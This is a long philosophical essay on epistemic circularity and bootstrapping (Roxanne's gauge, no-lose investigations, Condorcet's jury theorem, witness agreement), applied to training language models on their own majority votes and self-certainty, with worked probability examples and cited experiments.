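In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks what is wrong with using a source of belief to support itself. In his example, you look out of the kitchen window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. If I want to know whether you are right, I can look too, but then I am also relying on perception. A camera doesn't help, because someone has to look at the photograph. Alston also imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could calculate where a goldfinch must have been, much as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before anyone had seen it. But its laws and data would still come from observation.

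Less direct arguments for perception have the same problem. People who rely on their senses can predict and control events, and independent observers usually agree, which would be surprising if perception were unreliable. But people use their senses both to check their predictions and to learn that others agree.

Alston distinguishes epistemic circularity from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. "*p*, therefore *p*" is valid, but it can't establish *p*. A track-record argument for perception is epistemically circular. A typical premise is that someone believed at a certain time that there was a tree in front of them, and there was a tree. If 97% of a large and carefully chosen sample of such beliefs turn out to be true, the arguer concludes that perception is reliable. That conclusion isn't among the premises, but the arguer assumes it in practice by using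 perception to establish them. If asked repeatedly why the premises should be believed, the arguer would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of perception. The circularity depends on the arguer's situation, not on the argument's logical form, so beings who could detect trees without using their senses could give the same argument without circularity.

Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. A petrol gauge is not basic, since a dipstick can test it. Alston thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. Someone who checks a memory against a diary has to remember what the words in the diary mean, and any argument that reasoning is reliable is itself a piece of reasoning. Alston doesn't claim to have proved that any source is basic. He hasn't ruled out, for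 example, that an argument that uses no observation, like the one Descartes attempted, could establish that perception is reliable.

Alston concludes that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose, as dogmatists hold, that perceptual experience is enough to justify a belief when there is no reason for doubt. Then the premises about trees are justified even if nobody has yet justified the claim that perception is reliable, and those premises can justify that claim. Alston also argues that demanding more would be arbitrary. If experience justifies a belief only together with a justified belief that experience is reliable, one can ask why that combination is enough without a further belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. The demand has to stop somewhere, and he sees no reason not to stop at experience.

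Alston accepts two limits. A circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts perception, because that person will also doubt the premises. Nor can anyone justify a belief by argument, then justify every premise, and so on until nothing is left unexamined. With perception, the claim that it is reliable soon turns up among the premises, and the argument becomes logically circular. He thinks no belief can meet this standard, so failing it doesn't count against perception in particular. In a later book he added that a crystal-ball gazer could also say that if the crystal ball is reliable, its track record can show this. A circular argument therefore doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust.

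Richard Fumerton denied that a source of belief can be used to justify its own reliability. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote in 1995. He said the same of memory and induction, and called such attempts "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity". His target was externalism, the view that a belief's justification can depend on facts the believer is unaware of, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. If reliability alone were enough for justification, someone could use a reliable faculty to justify believing that it is reliable, and Fumerton took this as a powerful reason to think externalism is false.

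Roxanne's case gives Fumerton some support. She seems to have learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable, even though nobody doubts it, so the problem can't be only that her argument would fail to persuade a doubter. The case is weaker evidence about perception as a whole, because Roxanne can check the gauge with a dipstick before trusting it, but nobody has a comparable way to check all of perception at once.

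## What is wrong with bootstrapping, and does label-free training share the fault?

Most philosophers who discuss Roxanne agree that she can't find out whether her petrol gauge works just by reading it, but they disagree about why. The explanation matters for label-free training. If her mistake is to trust an unchecked source at all, every unverified pseudo-label is suspect. But if her mistake is to conclude that the gauge is reliable, a developer can avoid it by not drawing that conclusion about the model. These philosophers wrote about gauges, eyesight and testimony, so applying their arguments to training goes beyond what they claimed.

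### Roxanne and the training program, step by step

The table compares Roxanne's reasoning with majority-vote training on 17 × 24, where five of eight outputs give 408.

| Roxanne | Majority-vote training | Does training need this? |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the tank is full because the gauge reads "full" | Uses 408 as the pseudo-label because most outputs give it | Yes, but nobody has to believe it |
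| Notes that the gauge reads "full" | Records 408 as the most frequent answer | Yes |
| Infers that the gauge was right | The most frequent answer matches the pseudo-label | No |
| Counts ten correct readings out of ten | The same match occurs on every question | No |
| Concludes that the gauge is reliable | Someone concludes that the model's majority answers are reliable | No |
| No counterpart | The update makes 408 more likely | Yes |

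Roxanne forms a new belief about an unchanged gauge, whereas label-free training changes a model without requiring anyone to form a belief about it. A developer who says "I don't know whether these answers are right, but I'll train on them and test the result" hasn't reasoned as Roxanne did. Similarly, a driver can sensibly stop for petrol when an untested gauge reads low, even with no opinion about whether the gauge is accurate.

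Someone who uses the pseudo-labels as an answer key makes Roxanne's mistake. The model's majority answers will match the pseudo-labels 100% of the time, whatever the right answers are. On this question, the individual outputs will match them 62.5% of the time, which is the average reward in the training log. That reward measures agreement but is easy to misread as accuracy.

### Investigations that cannot lose

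Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, starts from an old idea in epistemology: an investigation that can't undermine a claim can't support it either. Suppose someone plans to investigate a claim *p* between now (time 1) and a definite later time (time 2). Writing *J* for "is justified for her" and *K* for "she knows", the inquiry is a no-lose investigation if it meets three conditions:

1. She has no justification for *p* now: $\neg J_1 p$.
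2. She knows now that she will have no justification for not-*p* later: $K_1[\neg J_2 \neg p]$.
3. She knows now that if *p* is true, she will have justification for it later: $K_1[p \rightarrow J_2 p]$.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification won't allow such investigations, apart from a few exceptions such as memory loss. In his example, the King of England has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The King orders Giacomo to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is true and convincing false ones if it isn't. Giacomo is a ladies' man, so the stories are true. But a theory that lets the King believe each story also lets him infer that the rumour is true, even though he arranged to hear such stories whether or not it was. Roxanne is in the same position if she knows how she will reason, because she can predict ten matches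 out of ten before she looks at the gauge.

Vogel had already offered a counterexample to this kind of complaint. The process by which people know that they are conscious can never give the answer "not conscious", yet nothing seems wrong with it. Titelbaum replies that this case fails the first condition, because anyone able to investigate whether they are conscious is already justified in believing that they are.

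Another difficulty is that Roxanne's procedure could produce evidence that her gauge is unreliable, because the needle might jump about wildly. Cohen concedes that the colours of his cards might likewise have looked unstable, so a steady run gives some evidence that his colour vision works. He thinks it is far too little, since a systematic fault need not produce any warning. And he can't learn anything from the procedure about the claim "my colour vision is reliable if I meet no warning signs".

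Titelbaum's principle is also hard to satisfy. A theory that respects it apparently has to accept scepticism, give up closure, let people trust their basic faculties without evidence, as Wright does, or hold that people can always tell when they lack justification. A reliabilist who keeps closure can do none of these, because an unreliable process may feel just like a reliable one. Such a reliabilist could instead accept no-lose investigations.

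Now suppose a developer has no labelled questions and plans to use a model's self-generated reward to judge whether a training run has improved its accuracy. The algorithm adjusts the model to increase that reward, so the developer can expect the reward to rise whether accuracy goes up or down. If it doesn't rise, the likely explanation is a bug or a poor choice of settings. The developer therefore knows in advance that the reward won't provide evidence that accuracy fell. If a rising reward could justify believing that accuracy had improved, this would be a no-lose investigation, so by Titelbaum's principle it can't justify that belief. Like Cohen's steady colours, the rising reward is still evidence of something, in this case that the optimisation is working.

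### The calculation

Bayes' theorem gives a parallel argument in terms of probability. Let *R* be the claim that the gauge is reliable and *E* an observed agreement. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid E)}{P(\neg R \mid E)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid R)}{P(E \mid \neg R)}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares the probability of agreement if the gauge is reliable with the probability if it is unreliable. Roxanne checks the gauge against a belief that she copied from it, so agreement is certain in both cases and the ratio is 1. Ten agreements multiply the odds by $1^{10} = 1$, so if she began with a probability of 0.5 that the gauge was reliable, she should still have 0.5 afterward.

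Suppose she uses a dipstick instead, and it agrees with a good gauge 95% of the time and with a bad one 50% of the time. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge is good by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. One agreement raises the probability that the gauge is good from 0.5 to about 0.66. The table shows the result after ten checks, assuming the checks are independent given the gauge's quality.

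| Agreements with the dipstick | Probability that the gauge is reliable |
|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 0.998 |
| 9 out of 10 | 0.970 |
| 8 out of 10 | 0.63 |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.08 |

The dipstick can raise the probability this far because it could also have lowered it.

A reliabilist can dispute which evidence goes into the formula. If the gauge works, the reliabilist says, Roxanne has justification for believing that the tank is full, not just a belief copied from the gauge, so her evidence is that the gauge matches the tank. Such a match is more likely with a good gauge. If the probability were 95% with a good gauge and 50% with a bad one, ten matches would again give a probability of 0.998 that the gauge is good. So the arithmetic alone doesn't refute reliabilism, and the dispute returns to whether Roxanne may count "the tank is full" as evidence. The difficulty for the reliabilist is still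 that Roxanne would record the same ten matches with a bad gauge.

### Rules that block a step

Titelbaum's principle counts against theories that permit Roxanne's reasoning, but it doesn't identify where her reasoning goes wrong. Jonathan Weisberg proposed an answer in 2010, a constraint he called No Feedback. In Cohen's simplified version, if someone reasons from premises to an intermediate conclusion, or lemma, and from the lemma to a further conclusion, and the premises alone don't support that further conclusion, then the lemma can't support it either. Roxanne's premises are that the gauge read "full" on day one, a quarter full on day two, and so on. These readings alone don't support the conclusion that the gauge is reliable, so under No Feedback, she can't support it by first inferring the fuel levels from them.

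Weatherson's *A Reductio for Reliabilism* (2009) draws on Weisberg to explain why the final induction is suspect. If the gauge had been wrong on day eight, Roxanne would have had no evidence of it, because her belief about the tank would have been wrong in the same way. So with this method she collects evidence only on the days when the gauge works.

Cohen objects that No Feedback also blocks much smaller steps. A card's looking red doesn't by itself support the claim that its apparent colour matches its actual colour. So under No Feedback, someone could know that the card looks red and is red, yet be unable to infer that the two match. This violates closure, so Weisberg considered restricting the constraint to inductive reasoning. Cohen then imagines an oracle who tells him that if his colour vision ever works a certain number of times in a row, it is reliable. He could then finish his card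 test with a deduction, which the restricted constraint permits, but the test would be just as absurd. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that Weisberg's ban is too broad.

Despite these problems, No Feedback describes a mistake that a developer could make. The premises are the eight outputs, the lemma is that 17 × 24 is 408, and the tempting conclusion is that the model gets this question right five times out of eight. The outputs alone don't support that figure, and adopting 408 as a pseudo-label doesn't add any support. No Feedback still allows the developer to believe the pseudo-label, because the eight outputs, together with a record of how often such majorities are right, may support 408 well enough.

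In 2008 Vogel suggested that the problem with bootstrapping is rule-circularity, which means using a rule to justify the belief that the same rule is reliable. He ruled this out whether the rule is used to reach that belief directly or to reach another belief that supports it. He compared bootstrapping to arguing that induction is reliable because it has worked in the past, which is itself an inductive argument.

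Cohen's oracle is a problem for this ban too, and he has a more basic objection. Vogel wanted to accept everything in the card test up to the perfect track record and reject only the last inference. But the belief that card 1 is red comes from applying the rule "if it looks red, it is red", and it supports the conclusion that colour vision is reliable. Taken literally, the ban therefore rejects that belief too, which undermines the ordinary perceptual knowledge Vogel was trying to protect. Vogel could limit the ban to the final conclusion, but Cohen sees no reason why a rule should be able to establish its own perfect record but not its own reliability.

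Majority-vote training uses the rule "take the most frequent answer as correct". A program can apply this rule to ten thousand questions without anyone drawing a conclusion about the rule itself, so the training alone doesn't break Vogel's ban. A developer would break it by citing the pseudo-labels as evidence that majority answers are usually right, but not by testing the rule on labelled questions, because the answer key doesn't come from the rule.

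Training also creates a problem that does not arise with Roxanne's car. The update makes the majority answer more frequent, so the next vote on the same question will probably produce the same answer by a larger margin. Treating the larger margin as new support for the answer counts the first vote twice.

### Beliefs that would persist if they were false

In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they wouldn't have believed it had it been false. Philosophers now call this condition sensitivity. Roxanne's belief that the gauge is reliable isn't sensitive, since she would have reached the same conclusion even if the gauge had been unreliable. Titelbaum regards sensitivity as an earlier expression of the aversion to no-lose investigations, along with Karl Popper's view that a theory is testable only if it is falsifiable. But sensitivity depends on what would have happened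 if the belief had been false, while whether an investigation is no-lose depends on what the investigator knows beforehand.

Sensitivity conflicts with closure. If knowledge requires sensitivity, the father in the furniture shop can know that the table is red, because a table of another colour would probably have looked different. But he can't know that it isn't a white table under red lights, because if it were, he would still believe that it wasn't. Nozick accepted this result and gave up closure. Sensitivity also seems too strict for justification. Someone who posted a letter last week has good reason to believe that it arrived, but would believe so even if it had been lost.

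The condition is awkward to apply to a pseudo-label in mathematics, because 17 × 24 couldn't have been anything but 408. It is easier to apply to claims about the training, such as the claim that a run improved accuracy. A developer who infers this from a rise in reward would probably still believe it if accuracy had fallen. A developer who compares the old and new models on 500 labelled questions would probably notice a substantial fall.

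### Does justification for trust have to come first?

Barnett thinks that Roxanne goes wrong on day one, when she believes that the tank is full, because people are justified in trusting a source only if they already have justification for believing that it is reliable. On this view, her mistake has nothing specifically to do with circularity. Barnett's other example is Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and believes him when he says yes. By Barnett's standard, Raymond would have been equally unjustified in believing the stranger about the weather.

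This explanation is the most damaging to pseudo-labels. It implies that the model's votes don't justify a reader in believing 408 unless the reader already has some reason to think such votes are reliable.

Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that the requirement demands too much reflection. A young child who sees a red cube knows it is there, even if she can't form an opinion about whether her eyesight is reliable. The objection is strong for perception but weak for language models, because someone reading a model's answers can look for test results first, and people can know things without the model.

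Cohen now agrees, at least for theories that base justification on evidence, that justification for believing perception reliable must come before justified perceptual beliefs. To avoid scepticism, he needs a way to get it without using perception. His solution is suppositional reasoning, in which one assumes something for the sake of argument, sees what follows, and then drops the assumption. Before looking at a card, he reasons:

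1. Suppose that the card looks red.
2. Then it is red, by the rule that takes people from how things look to how they are.
3. So, dropping the supposition, if the card looks red, it is red.

The same reasoning works for every colour. Before the test, then, he already has some justification for believing that the card's apparent colour will match its actual colour. When he looks, he learns only which colour it is. Cohen concludes that the card test contains no faulty step but can't add to the initial justification. This would explain why bootstrapping feels like "spinning one's wheels". Cohen admits that the solution is surprising, because it implies that people can have justification for believing a fact about the world without any observation, but he thinks that every theory with fallible rules of inference has the same consequence.

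Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, replies that the rule doesn't apply to suppositions. An experience of red can justify the belief that something is red only if a person actually has the experience, rather than imagining it. In a logical proof, people may draw conclusions from a supposition because they know what follows from it. To do the same with the supposition that something looks red, Cohen would already have to know that things that look red are generally red.

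Van Cleve illustrates this with Descartes, who held that anything a person clearly and distinctly perceives is certain. An atheist could therefore be certain of a theorem while clearly perceiving that it was true. But later, when he only remembered having perceived it, he would need the general principle that such perceptions are true to remain certain. Descartes thought he could prove this principle from the existence of God, but that the atheist had no way to prove it. If suppositional reasoning worked, the atheist could prove it in four lines: suppose that I clearly perceive *P*; then *P* is true; so if I clearly perceive *P*, it is true; and the same holds for any *P*. Van Cleve thinks Descartes would rightly have objected to this proof, in which case the bootstrapping problem remains unsolved.

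Even if Cohen is right about perception, his solution doesn't extend to majority votes. He holds that the correctness of a basic rule of inference is a necessary truth about rationality. That is hard to believe of the rule "if most of this model's samples give 408, the answer is 408", because whether it works depends on the model and the questions, and people have to find that out by testing.

Weisberg also argued that prior knowledge of reliability doesn't end the problem, because someone could start with a reliable source and bootstrap to the conclusion that it is super-reliable. Cohen's reply, which is more useful here, is that small risks of error add up. Suppose a developer has found from labelled questions that a model's majority answers are right 80% of the time. The developer can be 80% confident in each new answer. But if errors are independent, the probability that ten such answers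 are all right is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11, so the developer can't record ten successes and conclude that the model is right more than 80% of the time.

Weisberg also described a more modest reasoner, Starla, who knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads its first sentence, believes it, and becomes very slightly more confident that the second will be true. Cohen agrees that she shouldn't become more confident. She already expected the first sentence to be true, and by reading it she learned only what it said. Similarly, a developer who sees that a model's majority answer is 408 learns only what the model answered, and has no reason to revise the 80%.

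### Defences of bootstrapping

Some philosophers accept reasoning like Roxanne's. Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. According to Altschul, Van Cleve and Michael Bergmann both hold that such reasoning can justify believing that a source is reliable. Bergmann argues that a source's own track record can provide this justification when nobody doubts the source, but can't remove a doubt someone already has. He thinks people mistakenly reject the reasoning in the first case because they are thinking of the second. *Easy knowledge* relies on a similar distinction between transferring support to a conclusion and begging the question against a sceptic.

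Roxanne neither trusts nor doubts the gauge before she starts, so she doesn't fit neatly into either context. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cases of mere ignorance "disturbing", because Bergmann's kind of account still lets people move too easily from ignorance to knowledge. Altschul finds it obvious that a responsible person would look for independent evidence, such as an optometrist's opinion about their eyesight. Kallestrup's *Bootstrap and rollback* (2012) also rejects attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge. Bondy's *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* argues that the premises of epistemically circular arguments don't transmit their justification to the conclusion.

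With language models, the relevant case is a source whose reliability is in doubt. Developers train a model further because it gets some questions wrong, and a user who asks whether to believe its answers is already questioning its reliability. Melchior (2024), in *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, argues that if someone doubts that a source is reliable, it is rational for them to suspend judgement about what it reports. Such a user can't use the model's answers to build a track record, because they don't yet accept that any of the answers are right. So even if Bergmann is right about unquestioned sources, that doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether to trust a model.

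Hilary Kornblith defends reliabilism differently, by arguing that it doesn't count bootstrapping as justified. Roxanne's method would certify a broken gauge as readily as a working one, so it is an unreliable way to find out which gauges work, and by the reliabilist's own standard her conclusion is unjustified. Vogel had objected that this depends on how one describes the method, since any process belongs to both reliable and unreliable types. Briesen replies that reliabilists face this difficulty everywhere. Someone who sees a maple through a closed window is recognising a familiar tree, which is reliable, but is also classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which sounds unreliable. Reliabilists need a principled criterion for choosing the right description in any case, and Briesen thinks a good one would count Roxanne's method as unreliable.

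Weatherson argues that Kornblith's proposal makes matters worse. Someone who cooks beans and then rice finishes cooking both the rice and the meal when the rice is done. Likewise, Roxanne's belief that the gauge has been right every time completes both a long, unreliable process of testing a gauge against itself and a short, reliable process of deduction from justified beliefs. If a reliable process is enough to make a belief justified and an unreliable one is enough to make it unjustified, her belief is both justified and unjustified, so reliabilists have to give up one of these principles.

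Kornblith's test is still a good way to compare training procedures. One developer might train many models on their own majority answers, including some models whose majority answers are mostly wrong, and declare success whenever the reward rises. This method will count good and bad runs alike as successes. Another developer might make the same updates but keep a new model only if it beats the old one on labelled questions. The training is equally risky, but the second developer can tell much more reliably whether it worked. Vogel's complaint applies too, because a procedure's success rate depends on which runs one counts. A method might succeed in most published runs on mathematics and fail in most runs on some other subject.

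*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* offers a further defence. It argues that believing a witness is reliable solely because he says so is dogmatic, but that using a large and varied body of his testimony to assess him can be harmless if done critically. Roxanne's gauge provides no such material, since she never gets two readings of the same tank that could conflict. Sampling a model 64 times on the same question does provide it, because the answers can conflict with each other.

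### What varying confidence adds

Roxanne's count is always perfect, whereas a model's vote shares vary from question to question. These shares give some information about accuracy without labels. If a question has only one right answer and five of eight outputs give 408, then at most five of the eight are right. Disagreement therefore puts an upper limit on accuracy, but there is no lower limit, since even eight identical outputs may all be wrong.

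Sampling a model repeatedly can produce scattered answers, which would be evidence that the model is unreliable, so it is not a no-lose investigation. Unanimous answers can therefore be evidence that it is reliable, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the samples are to share an error.

To turn a vote share into a probability, a developer needs labelled questions. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 60% of them, and that it gets at least six of eight votes on 80% of the questions where it is right and on 30% of those where it is wrong. For a new question of the same kind, six or more votes raise the probability that the answer is right from 0.60 to 0.80, and fewer than six lower it to 0.30. The model's confidence is then evidence about whether its answer is right, much like a reading from a gauge that Roxanne has tested.

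Suppose the developer then trains the model to agree with itself. Accuracy stays at 60%, but majorities of six or more now occur on 98% of the questions where the majority answer is right and on 96% of those where it is wrong. Such a majority now raises the probability that the answer is right only from 0.60 to about 0.605, because training has removed most of the disagreement that made agreement informative. These figures are invented, and a real run might preserve more of the difference. But the developer couldn't tell from the self-generated reward, which would rise sharply in this example just as it would if every answer had become correct.

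### A developer with independent evidence

Unlike Roxanne, a developer who has tested a model's confidence against known answers has independent evidence of how reliable it is. The test could have gone badly, the answer key didn't come from the model, and the developer had the results before trusting any new answer. For questions like those in the test, the developer can reasonably believe a pseudo-label to the degree the results support. Training on such pseudo-labels is then an ordinary use of fallible evidence, and the objection to bootstrapping doesn't apply.

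But the model was tested before training changed it. Roxanne would be in a similar position if she checked her gauge with a dipstick for ten days and then gave it to a mechanic, who adjusted it every night so that the needle settled more firmly wherever it last pointed. Her ten checks would be good evidence about the old gauge. To trust the adjusted one, she would need to use the dipstick again or know how such adjustments have affected similar gauges.

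If the starting model supplies all the pseudo-labels before training begins, the developer's original test still applies to them, but not to the answers the trained model will give. If the program takes a new vote at every step, as in TTRL, each new set of pseudo-labels comes from a changed model, and the original test becomes weaker evidence about them as training goes on.

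## When is agreement with oneself evidence of being right?

In *Philosophical Investigations* (revised edition 2009; first published 1953), Wittgenstein considers someone who is unsure whether they have remembered a train's departure time correctly, and who checks by picturing the timetable page. He argues that the remembered page can't confirm the remembered time unless the memory of the page can also be tested. Otherwise, it is as if someone bought several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report was true. He writes that justification consists in appealing to "an independent authority".

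Sampling a model repeatedly can correct a mistake that it makes only occasionally, but not one that it usually makes. In the same way, if a smudge on a newspaper makes a 3 look like an 8, a second copy will probably show the right figure, but if the reporter got the figure wrong, every copy will have the same mistake.

### Witnesses who agree

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described a case in which agreement is strong evidence. Several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. One such report may count for little, but a false witness could tell any of a very large number of stories, so several are unlikely to tell the same false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his comparison of this coincidence to repeatedly drawing from a very large number of marbles and getting the one white marble every time.

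Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. Each witness names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent people at random. A witness names Smith with probability 0.2 if he is guilty and about 0.089 if he isn't, so each report naming him multiplies the odds of his guilt by 2.25. The table shows the probability that Smith is guilty for these witnesses and for two less reliable kinds.

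| Witnesses who name Smith | Each right 20% of the time | Each right 10% of the time | Each right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Suppose five witnesses all pick Smith out of ten suspects. Together they can make a strong case against him even if each witness is right only 20% of the time. If each is right 10% of the time, they do no better than chance, and their agreement isn't evidence either way. If they do worse than chance, their agreement is evidence that Smith is innocent.

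Lewis thought that agreement can strengthen credibility that the reports already have but can't create it. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that independence was enough. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, sides with Lewis, and the encyclopedia sketches his proof for two witnesses who both report *A*. If neither report alone changes the probability of *A*, then each report is as likely when *A* is false as when it is true. If the reports are also independent given the truth about *A*, the same holds for the pair, and by Bayes' theorem

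$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = P(A).$$

*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* defends BonJour's side with another case, in which witnesses independently name Smith from among ten suspects. We have as much reason to think the witnesses are liars as truth-tellers, yet their agreement seems to count heavily against Smith. It does, but a witness who is right half the time is far more accurate than chance, which would be right one time in ten. If liars pick an innocent person at random, one report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.10 to 0.50, and two raise it to 0.90. These witnesses are therefore credible in the sense that matters for Olsson's proof. Michael Huemer, who had earlier argued against BonJour, later changed his mind and questioned the proof's definition of independence. He showed that agreement can create support under looser definitions, though it doesn't always.

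Even when witnesses are credible and independent, more agreement between them doesn't always make their reports more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence based only on the content of the reports can guarantee that more coherent reports are more probable. They constructed two sets of three statements and showed that one set is more probable if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, while the other is more probable if they are more reliable. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing.

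Which of two agreed answers is more likely to be right can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. Suppose that there are ten suspects, half of them left-handed. In one case, two witnesses both say that Smith did it. In another, two witnesses both say that the culprit is left-handed. The agreement about Smith is more striking because it is more specific. If each witness knows the answer with probability *r* and otherwise guesses at random, then when *r* is 0.1, the probability that the witnesses are right is 0.33 for Smith and 0.60 for left-handedness. When *r* is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.90. Someone who doesn't know how reliable the witnesses are therefore can't tell which claim deserves more trust. The same applies to a model whose samples agree on a six-digit number for one question and on "yes" for another.

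### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known result about majority votes in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct, by an odd number *n* of voters who are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 such voters the figure is about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%. If each voter is right exactly half the time, adding voters makes no difference.

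When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. In a large vote, it is almost certain to win if 40% of voters choose it and the rest split among many wrong answers, and almost certain to lose if 45% choose the same wrong answer.

Real juries seldom meet the independence condition. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors don't observe the crime, so their votes all depend on the same body of evidence. Adding jurors can correct individual misreadings of that evidence, but if the evidence is misleading, as when someone has planted a fingerprint, careful jurors will all tend to reach the same wrong verdict, however many there are.

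In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together. In the trial with the planted fingerprint, for example, the jurors' votes may be independent, but each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Over many trials, the average juror may be right 60% of the time, but the votes are no longer independent, because a trial that misleads one juror will probably mislead the others.

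### Many samples from one model

Samples from a language model are independent for anyone who already knows the model's probabilities for the question, because the program draws each one separately. But a user doesn't know whether the model usually gets this question right. For that user, a wrong first answer makes a wrong second answer more likely, because both come from the same parameters and the same training text.

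Lewis's argument from the large number of possible false stories is also much weaker here. A model doesn't choose evenly among the endless wrong answers to 17 × 24. If it tends to take 17 × 4 as 58 instead of 68, it will often arrive at 398, so several samples can agree on 398 without much coincidence.

Suppose a model answers a set of problems, each with two possible answers. On every problem it gives one answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right on 60% of the problems. A single sample is then right 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). The table compares votes among this model's samples with votes among Condorcet's independent voters, each of whom is also right 54% of the time.

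| Number of votes | Independent voters | Samples from one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 11 | 61% | 58% |
| 101 | 79% | 60% |
| 1,001 | 99% | 60% |

Voting raises the model's accuracy by six points because it removes wrong answers on problems where the model's most common answer is correct. Those are 60% of the problems, and accuracy stops there however many samples the program draws, because a large vote only identifies the most common answer. On the other 40%, voting lowers accuracy from 30% with a single sample to 8% with a vote of eleven and almost zero with a vote of 101. Errors on different questions may still cancel out when the model trains on the answers.

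The gain from voting depends heavily on the subject. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared a vote of eight samples with a single output generated by taking the most probable token at each step. On GSM8K, a set of basic arithmetic word problems, the vote raised accuracy from 84.2% to 89.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy only from 32.4% to 34.3%. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would get 25%.

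The gains from voting shrink as the number of samples grows. Kang and colleagues found that going from 8 to 64 samples raised the same Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 89.4% to 91.0%. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.4%.

### Does confidence pick out the right answers?

Researchers have tested in several ways whether a model's confidence indicates that it is correct. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. Later studies asked models to state their confidence as a number, and generally found the numbers too high. More recent work compares confidence across several outputs to the same question, which is the comparison that label-free training relies on.

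Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty for this purpose on four math and code reasoning benchmarks, using the same Llama model. The table gives the average accuracy of several ways to choose an answer.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One output, taking the most probable token at each step | 46.02% |
| The first sample with a readable answer | 47.94% |
| The sample with the highest self-certainty | 52.71% |
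| Majority vote | 56.15% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 56.51% |

Self-certainty carries some information, since choosing by it beats taking the first readable sample by almost five points. But most of that information seems to be in the votes already. Giving more votes to outputs that rank higher in self-certainty improves on ordinary voting by less than half a point, even with whichever of four weightings did best on those same benchmarks. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing programs, where two samples rarely match and voting doesn't work. There, choosing by it did better than taking a single output for both models tested.

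They also found that relying on self-certainty alone can fail. When they chose the answer whose outputs had the highest average self-certainty, accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64, while majority voting improved. This is probably because a larger sample contains more rare answers, and a rare answer can have the highest average if it comes from a single unusually confident output. Intuitor can reinforce such outputs.

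Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, measured self-certainty at each step of a model's reasoning. They ran five small Qwen and Llama models eight times on each of 500 competition problems and sorted the outputs by whether the final answer was right. Correct outputs had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. Incorrect outputs often ran to the maximum length while their self-certainty fell.

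This comparison pools outputs from different problems, though. Easy problems may produce both confident working and correct answers, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the problems are.

A second experiment by Legrand and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it uses self-certainty to choose how to continue a single solution. At each step, the program samples several continuations and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty. This generally beat a single run, and in several cases it matched or beat a majority vote using similar compute. But when the program sampled 16 continuations per step from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 problems, accuracy was highest if it selected only during the first few steps, and selecting at every step lowered it. Legrand and colleagues attribute the drop to over-optimisation, in which repeated selection for confidence leads to brittle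 or degenerate reasoning. No training took place, so choosing more confident text can lead to worse answers even when the model stays the same.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of discrimination directly in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They used 10,000 trivia questions with known answers to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activations whether the answer the model is about to give is right. They then tested the probe on four sets of factual questions, using 1,000 questions from each set and ten answers to each question.

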